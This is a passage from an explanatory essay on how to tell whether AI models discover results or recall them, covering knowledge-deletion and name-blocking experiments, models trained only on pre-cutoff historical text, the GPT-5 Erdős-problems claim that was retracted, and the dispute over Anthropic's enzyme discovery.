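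In a milder intervention, the researchers left the weights unchanged but stopped four thinking models from writing the names of algorithms. Success fell by an average of 23.2 percentage points. Part of this drop may have come from blocking the first token of each name, because some of those tokens have other uses. For Dijkstra's algorithm, they included single letters such as "d" and "F", which programmers often use as variable names. But general programming and mathematics scores fell by only 3.7 and 6.0 points, which is too little to explain the largest drops. On an algorithm that finds the links with the smallest total weight whose removal splits a network in two, Qwen3-4B-Thinking's success rate fell from 69.5% to zero. So the names probably help models recall the methods.

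### Where to stop deleting

Pythagoras's theorem shows how hard it is to choose what to delete. The statement a² + b² = c² must be deleted, along with its proofs and the triangle with sides of 3, 4 and 5. So must the formula for the distance between two points, which is the same theorem written in coordinates. One of Yudkowsky's readers pointed out that the theorem is also a special case of the formula for the length of a vector. The equation of a circle, x² + y² = r², would also reveal the theorem.

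It is less clear what to do about the tools in a proof. Suppose we place four copies of the triangle in the corners of a square with side a + b, so that they leave a tilted square with side c in the middle. Adding up the areas gives

(a + b)² = 4 × (ab/2) + c²

The left side is a² + 2ab + b², and subtracting 2ab from both sides leaves a² + b² = c². This proof needs only the areas of squares and triangles and the expansion of (a + b)². Yang's forget-closure includes building blocks that lead to the result, so it would include these, which prove it in two lines. But a model that had lost them couldn't do school algebra, so its failure to prove the theorem would be no surprise.

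Logic doesn't determine how much to delete. The theorem follows from Euclid's axioms, so deleting everything that implies it would mean deleting axioms. Given the other axioms, the theorem and Euclid's axiom about parallel lines even imply each other. Yang allows the model to keep some axioms, but the tester still has to decide what else the model may know.

A reasonable rule would be to leave the model whatever knowledge the discoverer had. Euclid proves the Pythagorean theorem from areas in the first book of his *Elements* and doesn't cover similar triangles until the sixth. To test whether a model could match him, a tester would keep areas and could delete similar triangles. This rule is hard to apply when historians don't know what the discoverer had read.

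The task can also reveal part of the answer. A model asked to prove that a² + b² = c² doesn't have to notice the relationship, which may have been the harder part. Zhao and colleagues asked their models to invent a method that runs within a certain time, which revealed that such a method exists.

### Models that stop at a date

A developer can train a model only on text from before the discovery, instead of deciding what to delete. According to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, Google DeepMind chief executive Demis Hassabis has proposed training a system on knowledge available up to 1911, then seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as Einstein did in 1915. Hassabis would count a system that did this as artificial general intelligence.

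Several groups have trained models with historical cutoffs. *Introducing talkie* describes talkie, a model with 13 billion weights trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, as the largest its makers knew of. Its cutoff is too late for Hassabis's test, because people had written a great deal about relativity by then. TypewriterLM, described in *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), has a cutoff closer to the one the test needs.

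Asking a modern model to pretend that it is 1914 would be cheaper than training one on text from the period, but *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) reports that this didn't produce convincing results. Up to 20% of responses, depending on the model, included disclaimers such as not being familiar with something "as of 1914", which a person in 1914 wouldn't have known to make. The study concludes that only training on text from the period guarantees that a model will avoid anachronism.

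That guarantee depends on the dates being right. An old physics book with a modern preface could reveal the discovery. *A Language Model from 1913* tests for such leaks using 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. If a model is right about an event after its cutoff, later text has probably got into its training data. Leaked modern accounts of earlier events are harder to detect, because the model could also have learned about those events from text written before the cutoff.

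A model can also know too little about the years just before its cutoff. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) tested a model of Classical Chinese with a cutoff of 1840 by measuring how well it predicted histories of each year. Its predictions began to worsen before 1840. Most of its text from the Qing dynasty consists of court chronicles that end in 1820, and the next chronicles date from 1856. Models without that cutoff also showed some decline, so the measure isn't exact. Similarly, a model would lack what a scientist in 1911 knew about recent work from letters and conversations that never reached print.

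The biggest problem at present is that these models are weak. In *Chronologic* (2026), which tests how well models represent the past, recent reasoning models scored above 90% on knowledge questions and on filling gaps in text. Talkie wasn't a strong performer when it had to write its own answers, though it did better than GPT-4o at writing passages that fit a period. If a model like this failed to find general relativity, it would probably be because it can't reason well enough about anything. A tester could check by giving it Einstein's derivation and asking it to complete missing steps. Developers can't train it on as much text as a modern model because not enough old text exists.

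It would be impressive if the model found general relativity, but it wouldn't be starting from nothing. Einstein had already published the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent, and mathematicians had worked out much of the geometry he needed. The tester would have to choose a question that didn't point to the answer. Marking the answer would be easier, because general relativity accounts for 43 seconds of arc per century in the motion of Mercury's orbit that astronomers couldn't otherwise explain.

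Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, doubts that language models could do this. Einstein described discovery as an intuitive jump from experience to axioms, followed by deduction. Zahavy thinks that models are quickly getting better at deduction but have no way of making the jump. If so, a model might derive the consequences of general relativity from its axioms but never arrive at the axioms. Yang's test wouldn't detect this failure, because it supplies the axioms. Zahavy supports the claim with argument rather than experiment, and Hassabis's test would be a good way to check it.

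### The Erdős problems

When a company announces a discovery, outsiders usually have to judge where it came from without deleting anything. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more. Thomas Bloom, who keeps a website listing the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, replied that Weil had misrepresented what happened. GPT-5 had found papers that already contained solutions, and "open" on the website meant only that Bloom didn't know of a solution.

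Weil deleted the post. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher who had also publicised the results, said that the solutions came from the literature but that finding them was still valuable. He has a point, since a specialist who maintained the list had missed these solutions. But finding a solution in a paper is no evidence that GPT-5 could have derived it. This dispute was easy to settle because anyone could read the papers.

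### The enzyme dispute

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had identified an unusual system in viruses that infect bacteria, according to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* In this system, a repeating pattern of DNA sits beside the gene for an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Anthropic claimed only the pattern as new, acknowledging that earlier researchers had identified the enzyme. Nobody has yet established what the system does.

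Anthropic's biologists had asked Claude to search a database for interesting new examples of such enzymes, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours and picked out 3,500 enzymes, which Anthropic narrowed to 20. One of the agents noticed the pattern. Anthropic said its scientists had given only high-level direction.

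Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had studied the same system for four years but hadn't published its findings. He had used Claude for much of that time and shared key results with it. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he says he is concerned that Anthropic used this information to train later models. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, a report in Russian, says he had uploaded drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about the enzymes.

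Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. It also said that it hadn't trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its biology team couldn't see them. NDTV found no established evidence that Anthropic had used Mestre's work.

If Mestre's account is right, his group found the pattern first, but that doesn't show that Claude learned it from him. He says his group analysed the same data, from a 2022 experiment, that Anthropic says Claude found by itself. Two careful searches of the same data could easily lead to the same pattern. But outsiders can't check Anthropic's training data, and a model that had seen a draft might have needed to remember only which enzyme to look at.

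Anthropic could let an independent examiner search the training data for distinctive passages from Mestre's drafts. It could also repeat Claude's search for the pattern with an older model. Mestre says his group found the associated RNA molecules more than a year ago, so a model trained before then couldn't have learned about them from him. If that model found the pattern, Claude wouldn't have needed his drafts. If it failed, that might only be because older models are less capable.

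Researchers could also scramble the repeating DNA, much as Haklay and colleagues shuffled their agent's results, and run the current agents again. If the agents still reported a pattern beside that enzyme, they would be reciting it, but if they didn't, they could still have remembered where to look.
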